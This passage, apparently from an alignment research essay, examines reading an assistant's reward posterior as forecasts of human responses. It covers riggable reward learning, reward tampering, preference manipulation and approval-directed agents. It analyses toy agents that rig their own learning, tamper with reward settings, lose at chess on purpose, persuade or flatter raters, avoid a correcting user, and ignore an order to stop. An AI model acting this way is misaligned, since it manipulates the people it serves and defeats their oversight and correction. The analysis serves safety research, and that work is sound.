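Whether the condition holds depends on what the agent can do, because each new option adds differences in reward that the forecasts must determine. It also depends on which kinds of people the agent considers possible. If θ also records how she errs, and the agent allows for every possible planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no list of responses will satisfy the condition. This includes anything she might say when asked, since speech is also behaviour. A full translation therefore always depends on some assumption about how responses reflect reward.

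### Asking about the robot's own options

Given such an assumption, adding responses can help a great deal. The person's own menu of two items was too coarse to distinguish 0.51 from 0.99. Asking her which of the robot's three large batches she would like does distinguish them, because she chooses 50 of each at 0.51 and 90 paperclips at 0.99.

A forecast of this one answer still isn't enough, because the robot also needs to know how much she would lose if it guessed wrong. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would choose 50 of each and a 40 percent chance that she would choose 90 paperclips. It might believe that θ is 0.51 or 0.99, with those probabilities. The mean is then about 0.70, and the robot should make 90 paperclips, although she would probably have chosen 50 of each. If it instead believes that θ is 0.51 or 0.57, with the same probabilities, its forecast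 is the same, but the mean is about 0.53 and it should make 50 of each.

A graded question supplies this. A batch with *x* of each item is worth *x* to her whatever θ is, so we can use it to measure the value of other batches. We draw *x* at random between 0 and 90 and ask whether she would rather have 90 paperclips or *x* of each. She takes the paperclips if *x* is below 90θ, which happens with probability θ. The probability the robot gives to her saying "paperclips" therefore equals the mean of its belief about θ, and the robot should make 90 paperclips if that probability is above 5/9. The two robots from the beginning, with priors of 5 and 20 percent that θ is 0.99, make the same forecasts about what she will make, but they give her answering "paperclips" probabilities of 0.534 and 0.606 respectively.

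*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports a similar fix for training language models. In its model, each answer has an average reward and a spread, and comparisons between pairs of answers can't determine both. Also asking whether an answer's reward is above each of two fixed thresholds does determine both. For instance, if 84 percent of judgements put an answer above a threshold of 0 and 50 percent put it above a threshold of 1, its average must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1.

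These repairs add assumptions as well as questions. The measuring rod works only if 60 of each is worth twice as much to her as 30 of each. That is true by definition in the game, but someone with a small desk might have no use for more than 20 staples. Her answers would still be valid data, but the robot would misinterpret them.

### Whether hypothetical answers are events

Nobody will ask most of these questions. That is awkward for a view derived from de Finetti's, because a bet on what she would say can't be settled unless someone asks her.

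One way around this is to bet on the answer and call off the bet if nobody asks the question. The forecaster buys a ticket that pays $1 if Alice is asked and says yes, pays nothing if she is asked and says no, and is refunded if nobody asks her. The ticket's fair price in dollars is the probability that she says yes given that she is asked. De Finetti used called-off bets to define conditional probability. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) state the same idea in terms of preferences. We can compare two acts, supposing an event happens, by comparing versions of them that have identical results if it doesn't.

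Called-off bets have two weaknesses here. A forecaster who is certain that nobody will ask has no reason to prefer one price to another, because she expects to get her money back. The price also reflects only the cases where someone asks, which may differ from the rest. Suppose Rob asks Alice about the tenth of her hotel bookings that she looks doubtful about, and she approves 20 percent of them. She would approve 70 percent of the others. The fair price of a called-off bet on her approval is 20 cents, but she would approve a randomly chosen booking 65 percent of the time. To decide whether to book without asking, Rob needs a forecast for the bookings he doesn't ask about.

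Random audits deal with both weaknesses. A lottery independent of everything else picks one booking in a hundred, and somebody asks Alice the question about it. The chance that she says yes in an audit therefore equals the chance that she would say yes if asked about any booking. If de Finetti's squared penalty applies only to audited bookings and is a hundred times as large, the forecaster expects the same penalty as if every booking were checked, so she still does best to announce what she believes.

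When single answers satisfy the condition, each audit needs to ask Alice only one question, because the expected difference in reward is a sum of separate forecasts. This avoids asking her every graded question at once, where answering one could change her answer to the next. In the paperclip game, each audit can draw a new *x*.

With audits in place, what Alice would say if asked is close enough to an ordinary event that someone who, like de Finetti, assigns probabilities only to observable events could accept it. But audits can only cover questions that somebody can actually ask her. Alice can spend an afternoon thinking about a hotel, but nobody can check what she would approve after a thousand years of reflection. She can also give her opinion of a catastrophe from a description, but that may differ from what she would say after living through it. Forecasts of what she would say after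 the thousand years or the catastrophe can't be tested, so in these cases the predictivist has no better claim than the literalist to be talking about something observable.

An audit scheme also doesn't make the forecasts accurate. Until some answers come in, the robots that started at 5 and 20 percent still act on their priors. The scheme gives the robots something to disagree about under both readings, and the person's answers can settle the disagreement if she answers as the robots assume and doesn't choose her answers to steer them.

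### Declining to act on hidden differences

A stricter predictivist could forbid the agent to act on any difference that the available responses can't reveal. Econometricians have methods that come close to this. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) splits a prior into a belief about the distribution of the data, which observations can update, and a belief about the structure behind the data given that distribution, which observations can't update. In the paperclip game, the updatable part is the robot's forecast of what she will make, and the other part includes the odds of 0.51 against 0.99. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that even with unlimited data, an ordinary Bayesian decision can depend on the part that never updates. The remedy is to consider every possible version of that part and guard against the worst.

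For the robot, this means that once a perfect chooser has made two paperclips, θ could be anywhere between one half and 1. To guard against the worst, the robot can then compare batches by the lowest reward each might bring, or by their largest regret, the most each could fall short of the best batch.

| The robot makes | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 45 | 5 |
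| 50 of each | 50 | 40 |
| 90 staples | 0 | 90 |

A robot that maximises the lowest reward makes 50 of each, and one that minimises the largest regret makes 90 paperclips. The designer no longer needs an arbitrary prior but must now pick a rule, and the person's responses provide no evidence about which rule to pick. The choice can greatly affect the reward. If θ is 0.99, the robot that makes 50 of each gets about 39 less than it would from the best batch. Doing nothing is worse than making 50 of each, because it is worth 0 whatever θ is, while 50 of each is always worth 50.

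The refusal does much more harm if it extends to every value that a person's responses haven't yet revealed. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he has never had occasion to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. An agent that ignored such values would be useless in new situations and dangerous in unprecedented ones. He proposes that the agent infer them from the person's other values. If someone cares about her health and knows that scorpions sting, she won't want one near her bed. People often reason like this about strangers and are usually right.

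A predictivist can use this proposal too, because the conclusion is a forecast that anyone can test by asking about scorpions. The rule would then apply only to differences that no possible response could reveal. That makes it less burdensome, but the agent has to work out which differences those are, which again depends on its assumptions about how people respond.

### Admitting a normative assumption

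Armstrong and Mindermann recommend stating the missing assumption openly. They call it normative because it concerns what counts as a mistake and which rewards are plausible, and it doesn't follow from any observation of behaviour. For example, a designer might assume that someone who complains about a batch dislikes it, or that nobody makes the worst choice every time. People evidently make such assumptions about one another, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

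Evidence about how a person reaches her decisions could supplement her responses. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his hand is even better because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reward is opposite. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

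Anyone who adopts this solution has to give up the claim that the posterior is *only* a forecasting device, because it becomes a set of forecasts plus a stated rule for turning them into comparisons between the agent's options. The literal reading needs the same assumption, since the data are no more informative for those who believe in a real reward. A literalist treats the assumption as a belief about the person, which could be false even if nobody ever finds out. A predictivist has to treat it as the designer's decision, which the designer can defend but can't be right or wrong about in the way a forecaster can be.

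A predictivist might turn the assumption itself into a forecast by having the agent predict which choices the person would call her own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this removes the need for a decision. They cite experiments from 1974 in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle involving choices between gambles. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An agent can forecast what such a person will say before and after hearing the argument, but somebody still has to decide which answer identifies her mistakes.

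## Whether the rereading holds when the agent can influence the responses

Some of Slovic and Tversky's subjects changed their minds after hearing an argument. An agent that decides whether a person hears the argument partly controls the answer it gets, so it is no longer forecasting events independent of its actions. De Finetti's theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only when the forecaster regards the events as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability.

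Suppose the person in the paperclip game picks items one at a time, and the robot makes 90 paperclips halfway through. She now has plenty of paperclips and will probably want staples. She is therefore much more likely to pick two paperclips before the batch and two staples after it than the reverse, although both sequences contain two of each.

The forecaster can partly repair this by treating only picks made in the same situation as exchangeable, which in effect gives her one θ for the picks before the batch and another for the picks after it. But a robot that chooses among three batches ten times can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of acts, and it will have evidence about very few of them. A reward function that makes each extra paperclip worth a little less than the last could cover all of these sequences with a few numbers. That is a good practical reason to keep a reward in the calculation,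 though a predictivist can still regard the reward as a compact summary.

Order also matters when the person is learning what she likes. Chan and colleagues found that a robot with the right model of how people learn could help them, while one that treated them as already knowing their reward could leave them worse off than no robot. Preferences that respond to the agent are even harder to handle. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave a guarantee for changing preferences, but it doesn't cover preferences of this kind. They also proved fundamental limits to learning good assistance if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

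### People who choose in order to teach

A person may also respond differently because of what she thinks the robot will infer. In the original paperclip game, someone who knows the robot is watching makes one of each item whenever θ is close to one half, while someone working alone does so only when θ is exactly one half. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, about 11 percent of people make one of each when they know the robot is watching, and none do when alone. A robot that had only watched people work alone, however many, would therefore assign zero probability to that choice, even for people who know it is watching.

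Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of behaviour in their navigation task, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In their illustration, a simulated person who only pursued reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A person who chose her route to teach the robot visited both good areas. Over the 500 reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching routes.

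The block-building game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied shows how a person can lose the ability to correct a robot. The person places a block at the side or on top, and then the robot places one. There are two possible shapes: the first needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. If the robot initially gives the first shape a 20 percent probability and assumes that the person builds as though alone, it completes the second shape whatever she does.

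Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot avoids this by reasoning in four steps:

1. Imagine a person who builds as though alone.
2. Imagine a naive robot that interprets her blocks on that assumption and usually, but not always, makes the move it thinks best.
3. Work out which block a person would place if she knew she was working with the naive robot.
4. Interpret the real person's block as a choice of that kind.

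If the naive robot is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, her expected scores in the third step are as follows.

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The first shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The second shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

For someone building the second shape alone, placing a block at the top or at the side was equally good. With the robot helping, the top is better, because a block there rules out the first shape and makes the naive robot's next move more reliable. A block at the side is therefore evidence for the first shape. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, a block at the side raises the robot's probability for the first shape from 20 to 95 percent.

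Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works perfectly when the person is fully rational, every goal has its own signal, and she loses nothing by signalling. With real people, the robot may be wrong about whether they are teaching. The table gives the share of cases in which the robot completes the wrong shape, assuming people never slip and 20 percent of them want the first shape.

| | People build as though alone | People teach |
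|---|---|---|
| Robot expects solo building | 20% | 20% |
| Robot expects teaching | 40% | 0% |

The 40 percent comes from people who want the second shape and happen to start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have questioned such robots for depending on this assumption. They reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. That seems right for someone who knows how the robot will interpret her blocks, but it is of little help to someone who doesn't.

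A predictivist can account for teaching by forecasting what the person will do given what she believes about the robot. The robot can't get this forecast from records of people building alone, so it assumes that solo builders and teachers have the same goal and works out how each would pursue it.

### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

The agent must also handle its own actions correctly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Someone who watches many experts learns that whenever an expert opens box 1, the prize is in it, which is a correct forecast about experts.

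Now suppose an agent learns from these records and has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like an expert's, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been equally certain after picking box 2. Its real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It arises because the agent's choice, unlike the expert's, was not caused by knowledge of where the prize is.

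The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, written do(*a*). For a hidden quantity θ, an action *a* and a later observation *o*, the two updates are

action as evidence: P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*).

The second leaves out P(*a* | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way. The agent can then learn from the effects of its action but not from having chosen it.

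This mistake could remove an assistant's reason to ask permission. In the hotel example, asking first was worth 18 to Alice, and booking outright was worth only 10. Suppose Rob learned from a human travel agent who knew Alice's tastes and booked only hotels she would like, which were worth 30 to her on average. If Rob treats its own decision to book as evidence that the hotel is good, it expects 30 from booking outright and doesn't ask.

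The forecasts that replace the reward posterior must therefore take the form P(response | do(action), history). Ortega and colleagues note that passive prediction works under very broad conditions, and that for exchangeable sequences it is ordinary Bayesian prediction. Predicting the results of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. The agent could learn some of this by choosing between safe actions at random, since a random choice carries no information about the person's tastes. Random choice is impractical for irreversible actions, so there the forecaster must rely on a causal assumption that neither reading supplies.

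### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Ortega and colleagues also consider a version of the game in which the choice comes first and determines where the prize is, so opening box 1 guarantees a prize in box 1. The records would look the same as before, with the expert always finding the prize. So we can't tell from a perfect forecast of past behaviour whether an assistant that always matches someone's tastes is detecting those tastes or creating them.

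In the email example, Hugh came to prefer whichever way of sorting he was used to, so either forecast came true. If he has an 80 percent chance of approving of the familiar way, de Finetti's squared penalty for a forecast of 80 percent averages 0.16 in both cases, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one forecast over the other.

Forecasts that depend on the agent's action remove the circularity. The agent can forecast what Hugh will approve of after a month of sorting by sender and what he will approve of after a month of sorting by date, and both forecasts can be correct. But they predict equal approval, so they don't help the agent choose. If Hugh preferred sorting by date before the agent arrived, the agent needs a reason other than his later approval to give that preference weight.

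### A child asking for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives precise conditions under which an agent can steer what it learns. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the full history of the agent's actions and observations.

In the main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. The child scores 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, so a child who wants a high score would rather hear "banker". Whether the child can get that answer depends on what each parent would say.

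| What the child believes about the parents | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | The same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
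| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on a fact about the world that the agent's actions can't change. The agent may be unsure of that fact, and it learns about the reward by learning about the world:

P(reward *R* | history) = Σ P(*R* | world) × P(world | history).

The sum runs over all the worlds the agent considers possible. When the parents agree, either can tell the child which world it is in.

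A process is unriggable if the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever strategy the agent follows. In the second row, the child expects an equal mix of banking and medicine whichever parent it asks. But the process is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fixed fact about that world determines it.

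Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. In the third row, the expected result depends entirely on whom the child asks, so the child is choosing its own reward and learning nothing.

### What goes wrong

An agent with a riggable process may do something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother takes one point off the reward for a banker or a doctor. In the third row, the child still asks her, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never does something worse by every standard, and that every riggable process would lead an agent to do so under some relabelling of the rewards.

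Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward rule so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50 percent chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50 percent chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

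Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid. The money is one step north of the start and is worth 10 if banking is right. A stethoscope is one step south and is worth 1 if medicine is right. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the first agent asks a parent, its reward is an equal mix of the rewards for the two careers. A second agent instead used the answer it would have received by walking straight to the mother. Her answer is also the standard for judging both agents.

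| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | The second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
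| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two cases, the ordinary agent knows exactly what both parents would say. In the first, it still walks to the mother and back, because its rule counts only answers it has heard. In the second, it avoids hearing an answer, because any answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. A rule that used the agent's forecast of the mother's answer would fix both problems, which favours working with forecasts. In the third case, the agent picks the nearer parent and follows the wrong answer whenever the two disagree.

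### Acting as though there were a fixed reward

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse (their Theorem 4). For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, although it may require a larger set of possible worlds. The larger set gives the same forecasts of what the agent will observe. Since the expected reward functions match, the same behaviour is best under both processes.

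The career example shows how the construction works when each parent is equally likely to give either answer. Write B for the banker's reward function and D for the doctor's. Before asking anyone, the child expects ½B + ½D. Hearing "banker" changes this to B, which adds ½B − ½D, and hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount. The construction starts from ½B + ½D and applies the changes for both parents' answers, including the one the child never hears:

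| What the parents would say | Fixed reward in that world |
|---|---|
| Both banker | 1.5B − 0.5D |
| One banker, one doctor | 0.5B + 0.5D |
| Both doctor | 1.5D − 0.5B |

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to give either answer, so the child averages the first two rows and gets B, as the original rule required. The answer the child doesn't hear makes no difference on average. This step of the proof assumes that the process is unriggable; otherwise, the unheard answers would not cancel out.

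The fixed rewards can be very odd. On the grid, if both parents would say banker, the money is worth 15 points and the agent loses half a point for picking up the stethoscope, although neither parent recommended anything like that.

Armstrong and colleagues' result resembles de Finetti's theorem, although this comparison is an interpretation that neither proof establishes. De Finetti shows that if the order of coin tosses doesn't matter to a forecaster's predictions, the forecaster acts as though the coin had a fixed, unknown bias. Armstrong and colleagues show that if an agent's strategy doesn't affect the expected rewards, the agent acts as though there were a fixed reward to discover. Both proofs derive the hidden quantity from the condition, so the forecasts alone are not evidence that it exists.

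The hidden reward resembles the coin's bias only partly. The bias is the long-run frequency of heads, and the forecasts determine the forecaster's distribution over it. Armstrong and colleagues' hidden reward isn't unique, and it depends on answers to questions that nobody asks. Their theorem also preserves only the expected reward. After the mother's answer, the original rule puts all its probability on the banking reward, while the new process still splits its probability between two strange rewards that average to the banking reward.

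The theorem applies to the chess player too, so the agent that loses on purpose can be described as learning about a fixed reward and doing its best to maximise it. This weakens the literal reading, because an agent can behave exactly as though it had discovered a real reward even when its learning rule allows it to reverse what its designers wanted. The theorem is little help to predictivists either. If the process is riggable, no such description exists, and they can't treat the posterior as a belief about a fixed reward even as a convenient fiction.

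### Forecasting what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. It can find out what that reward is but can't change it. If the agent instead has to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one that is easy to maximise. Writing a new reward no longer helps if the instruction refers to the reward that would have been there had nobody turned the agent on.

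The general method is to choose a default strategy in advance and use the reward the agent would have learned by following it:

P(*R* | world) = Σ P(history | default strategy, world) × P(*R* | history),

where the sum runs over all possible histories. The second agent on the grid worked this way, with walking to the mother as its default. The default does a great deal of work. If the designers had chosen the father, his answer would have been the correct one, and the ordinary agent's choice in the third case would have been perfect.

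*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares this counterfactual approach with direct learning, which assistance games use. In its example, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for collecting rocks. It can visit a user, who corrects the reward, or tamper with the reward itself. A direct learner is unsure what the user wants, so it visits her as soon as possible. A counterfactual learner that knows how she makes corrections can work out that she would have told it to collect diamonds, so it can start collecting them straight away.

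Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative about what she wants. A counterfactual learner has a similar reason to find out what she would have said. Both results rely on assumptions, including that the feedback affects the world only through the agent's actions. The desire for information can also be dangerous, since the agent might interrogate the user by force.

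A direct learner can't check its assumption about how feedback reflects the intended reward, because nobody observes that reward. The Boltzmann formula, for example, doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. A counterfactual learner can avoid this problem by observing how feedback arises, provided it arises the same way under the default strategy as it does in reality. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default.

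Counterfactual learning suits the predictive reading well because its target is a forecast of responses the agent can't influence. Designers could partly test such forecasts by running the default strategy for a random group of users. That would show how users respond on average, but not how a particular user would have responded if her assistant had behaved differently.

### Whether an assistance game can be rigged

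Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong discussed online whether an agent in an assistance game could rig its own learning. Shah argued that rigging arises when a system has two separate parts: an estimator that updates a belief about rewards by a fixed rule, and an actor that has a better model of the world than the estimator and acts to get a high score from it.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a woman wants a certain drug, and anyone forced to take a dose will then ask for more. The estimator ignores the forced dose and assumes that people ask for the drug 90 percent of the time if they want it and 10 percent of the time if they don't. A request therefore raises its probability that she wants the drug from 10 to 50 percent. The actor can foresee this increase and may force a dose on her to cause it. A single Bayesian agent that accounted for the dose's effect would expect the request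 whether or not she wanted the drug, so its probability would stay at 10 percent.

An assistance game has one agent of this second kind. Its reward is fixed from the start, and its best strategy maximises the expected reward under its original prior, so it can't gain by fooling itself. Shah accepted that the agent might still harm people if it had the wrong prior or the wrong model of how they behave, but he didn't count this as rigging.

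Armstrong replied that a fixed reward can lead to behaviour that looks the same. Suppose the agent assumes that people always know and express what they want, and knows in advance that she would refuse the drug if asked but would request it after a forced dose. One reward that fits both facts is "no drug if I ask her first, and the drug if I give it to her first". The agent can then give her the drug without asking and be acting correctly by that reward. He also pointed out that reasonable rewards can have this form. For example, a doctor should operate only if the patient consents, and an agent with that reward has a reason to talk the patient into consenting.

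Armstrong and Shah largely agreed in the end, and Armstrong acknowledged that he had misread Shah's claim. An agent that plays an assistance game optimally doesn't rig its learning relative to its own prior, but whether that protects anyone depends on the prior.

The drug case is a particular problem for the predictive reading. A list of what she would say in every situation includes both the refusal and the later request, and both forecasts are accurate. If the posterior is only a summary of such forecasts, the conditional reward summarises them perfectly. Someone who holds the literal reading can say that the forced request doesn't express what she really wants, but a robot can act on that only if its designers tell it which responses to discount or give it a way to work that out.

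### When the preferences themselves change

So far, the agent has mostly influenced what a person says about a fixed reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can change the reward itself. In its model, θ describes the person's current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can alter it.

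In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original view. For a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onwards. The original Bob would never want the system to show him this material, even if he became a believer, while the believer would always want it to, even if he stopped believing.

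Using only Bob's initial preferences protects him here but causes other problems. If Bob is already a believer when the system arrives, it will keep him one and bring him back to the belief if he changes his mind. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10.

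Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation should count, and find a flaw in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Each moment's preferences, as the person has them then | Often makes it worth changing her |
| Her final preferences | Ignores what she wanted before the system influenced her |
| Her initial preferences | Can prevent her from changing her mind |
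| The preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve them, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Each moment's preferences, with no influence on them allowed | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Her present preferences, looking only one step ahead | Allows tricks such as clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to decide which set that is |
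| All the preferences she could have, each at least as well as doing nothing would | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system knows all the possible preferences and exactly how its actions change them. It could therefore forecast every response of both Bobs, but the problem would remain. They also point out that the same numbers could fit a different story, in which the influence seems desirable. The forecasts would be identical, but most people would reach the opposite judgement about what the system should do.

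Believing in a real reward doesn't solve this either, because Bob has one real set of preferences before the change and another after it, and designers still have to decide how much weight to give each. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic that an assistant could make acceptable compromises, since people often help one another through changes like these without any theory of which preferences count.

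## Whether acting on forecasts changes the agent's incentives

Calling the reward posterior a forecast doesn't change what the agent does. In the hotel example, Rob asks Alice first on either reading, because asking is worth 18 and booking outright is worth only 10. Rob also keeps any reasons it had to question Alice, obey her or work around her.

An agent's incentives change only when its designers give it something different to maximise. Reading its reward posterior as a forecast of human responses does not do this, but the two are easy to confuse because both replace talk of reward with talk of responses. For example, "the agent forecasts what a person will approve of" could describe either how the agent states its beliefs or a new goal. Anyone who wants the new goal also has to specify which approval counts, since people may rate the same act differently before it happens, afterwards,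 and after the agent has influenced their opinions.

### Four objectives

Write *a* for a plan and *h* for everything the agent has seen so far. The agent could choose the plan that maximises any of these:

- expected reward: Σ P(θ | *h*) × E[reward | θ, do(*a*)], summed over the possible values of θ;
- forecast approval: E[A₀(*a*) | *h*], where A₀(*a*) is the rating she would give the plan if asked before it starts;
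- received approval: E[A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ | *h*, do(*a*)], where the A's are the ratings she actually gives as the plan unfolds;
- uninfluenced approval: E[A′(*a*) | *h*], where A′(*a*) is the rating she would give the plan if the agent had done nothing to influence her.

Christiano's approval-directed agent chooses each action to maximise forecast approval. An agent that maximises the approval it receives, called a feedback maximiser, can raise its score by producing better results or by changing the person who rates them. If the agent instead maximises forecast approval, or approval uninfluenced by its plan, she evaluates the plan but it doesn't affect how she rates it, so the agent gains nothing by changing her.

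Three invented choices show how the objectives differ. "Worth" means expected reward under the agent's posterior, and ratings run from 0 to 1.

In the first choice, an assistant can either spend all its time helping a person or spend some of it persuading her that it is doing well. Full help is worth 5, and she would rate it 0.8 both beforehand and afterward. Partial help plus persuasion is worth 3, and she would rate it 0.3 beforehand but 0.95 once the persuasion has worked.

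In the second case, the assistant can give the same plain help or try something unfamiliar that is worth 9. She would rate the unfamiliar action 0.4 in advance and 0.9 after seeing the results.

In the third case, she has ordered the assistant to stop. Even after it takes her order into account, continuing is worth 2 under its posterior and stopping is worth 0. She would rate continuing 0.1 and stopping 0.9.

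| The agent maximises | Plain help or persuasion | Plain help or unfamiliar action | Continue or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Plain help (5 against 3) | Unfamiliar action (9 against 5) | Continue (2 against 0) |
| Forecast approval | Plain help (0.8 against 0.3) | Plain help (0.8 against 0.4) | Stop (0.9 against 0.1) |
| Received approval | Persuasion (0.95 against 0.8) | Unfamiliar action (0.9 against 0.8) | Stop (0.9 against 0.1), if no later ratings are at stake |
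| Uninfluenced approval | Plain help (0.8 against 0.3) | Depends on whether seeing the results counts as influence | Stop (0.9 against 0.1) |

If the posterior is right, forecast approval gives up 4 by avoiding the unfamiliar action and 2 by stopping. The feedback maximiser gives up 2 by choosing persuasion.

Persuasion and the unfamiliar action have the same pattern of ratings, low before and high afterwards. A rule that uses the earlier rating handles persuasion well and the unfamiliar action badly, and a rule that uses the later rating does the reverse. The two cases differ in why the rater's opinion changed, which the ratings don't record. Uninfluenced approval is meant to handle this, but its designers have to decide what counts as influence. The person they imagine rates the unfamiliar action 0.9 if she has seen the results and 0.4 if she hasn't.

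The assistant could also describe the likely results before acting, and she might then give the unfamiliar action 0.9 in advance. But a description can persuade as well as inform, so this brings back the first choice.

### Reasons to manipulate and to resist correction

A feedback maximiser has an incentive to persuade people because it collects their later ratings. This is why a system that added up Bob's ratings gained by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, adding up a person's ratings as she makes them always gives an agent some reason to influence her if the period is long enough. Shortening the period removes some of these reasons but can create others.

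An agent that uses only the earliest ratings can keep a person from changing her mind. An approval-directed agent that makes a new forecast before each action would detect such a change. It would have no incentive to change her mind for the sake of later ratings, but it could still do so by accident.

A long horizon can also undo the feedback maximiser's good behaviour in the stop case. Suppose stopping earns 0.9 and ends the assistant's work, while continuing earns 0.1 now and 0.8 for each of two later tasks. Continuing earns 1.7 in total, so the assistant ignores the order to stop.

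Everitt and colleagues found similar differences with the agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises the reward it receives, changes its reward settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and collects both.

An agent that scores future outcomes by its present reward settings has no reason to tamper with them, but its response to correction depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user who would correct it and goes on gathering rocks. If it plans as though its present reward will guide all its later actions, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and it gathers diamonds as intended. This second agent accepts correction because it ignores how a change to its reward will affect its later behaviour, so it also won't protect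 a good reward from accidental damage.

The result also assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the settings, for instance, the agent might change them to convince the others that it will cooperate.

An approval-directed agent could have the same problem if it used today's forecast to score a plan lasting years, because it would have a reason to stop people from updating its forecaster. Scoring one action at a time avoids this as long as the overseer gives low ratings to actions that block an update.

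### Reasons to ask

If Rob maximised forecast approval, it would ask Alice about the hotel only if she would rate asking more highly than booking. Suppose questions annoy her, and she would rate asking 0.7 and booking 0.75. Rob would then book, although asking is worth 8 more. If she would always rate asking 0.9, Rob would ask even when it already knew the answer. The overseer therefore has to judge how much information is worth gathering, which an agent that maximises expected reward works out for itself.

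A feedback maximiser asks the user questions when the answers will help it earn higher ratings. It can learn what she wants this way, but also which kinds of flattery work on her. An agent that maximises uninfluenced approval, like a counterfactual learner, has a reason to find out her opinions but not to change them.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the situation

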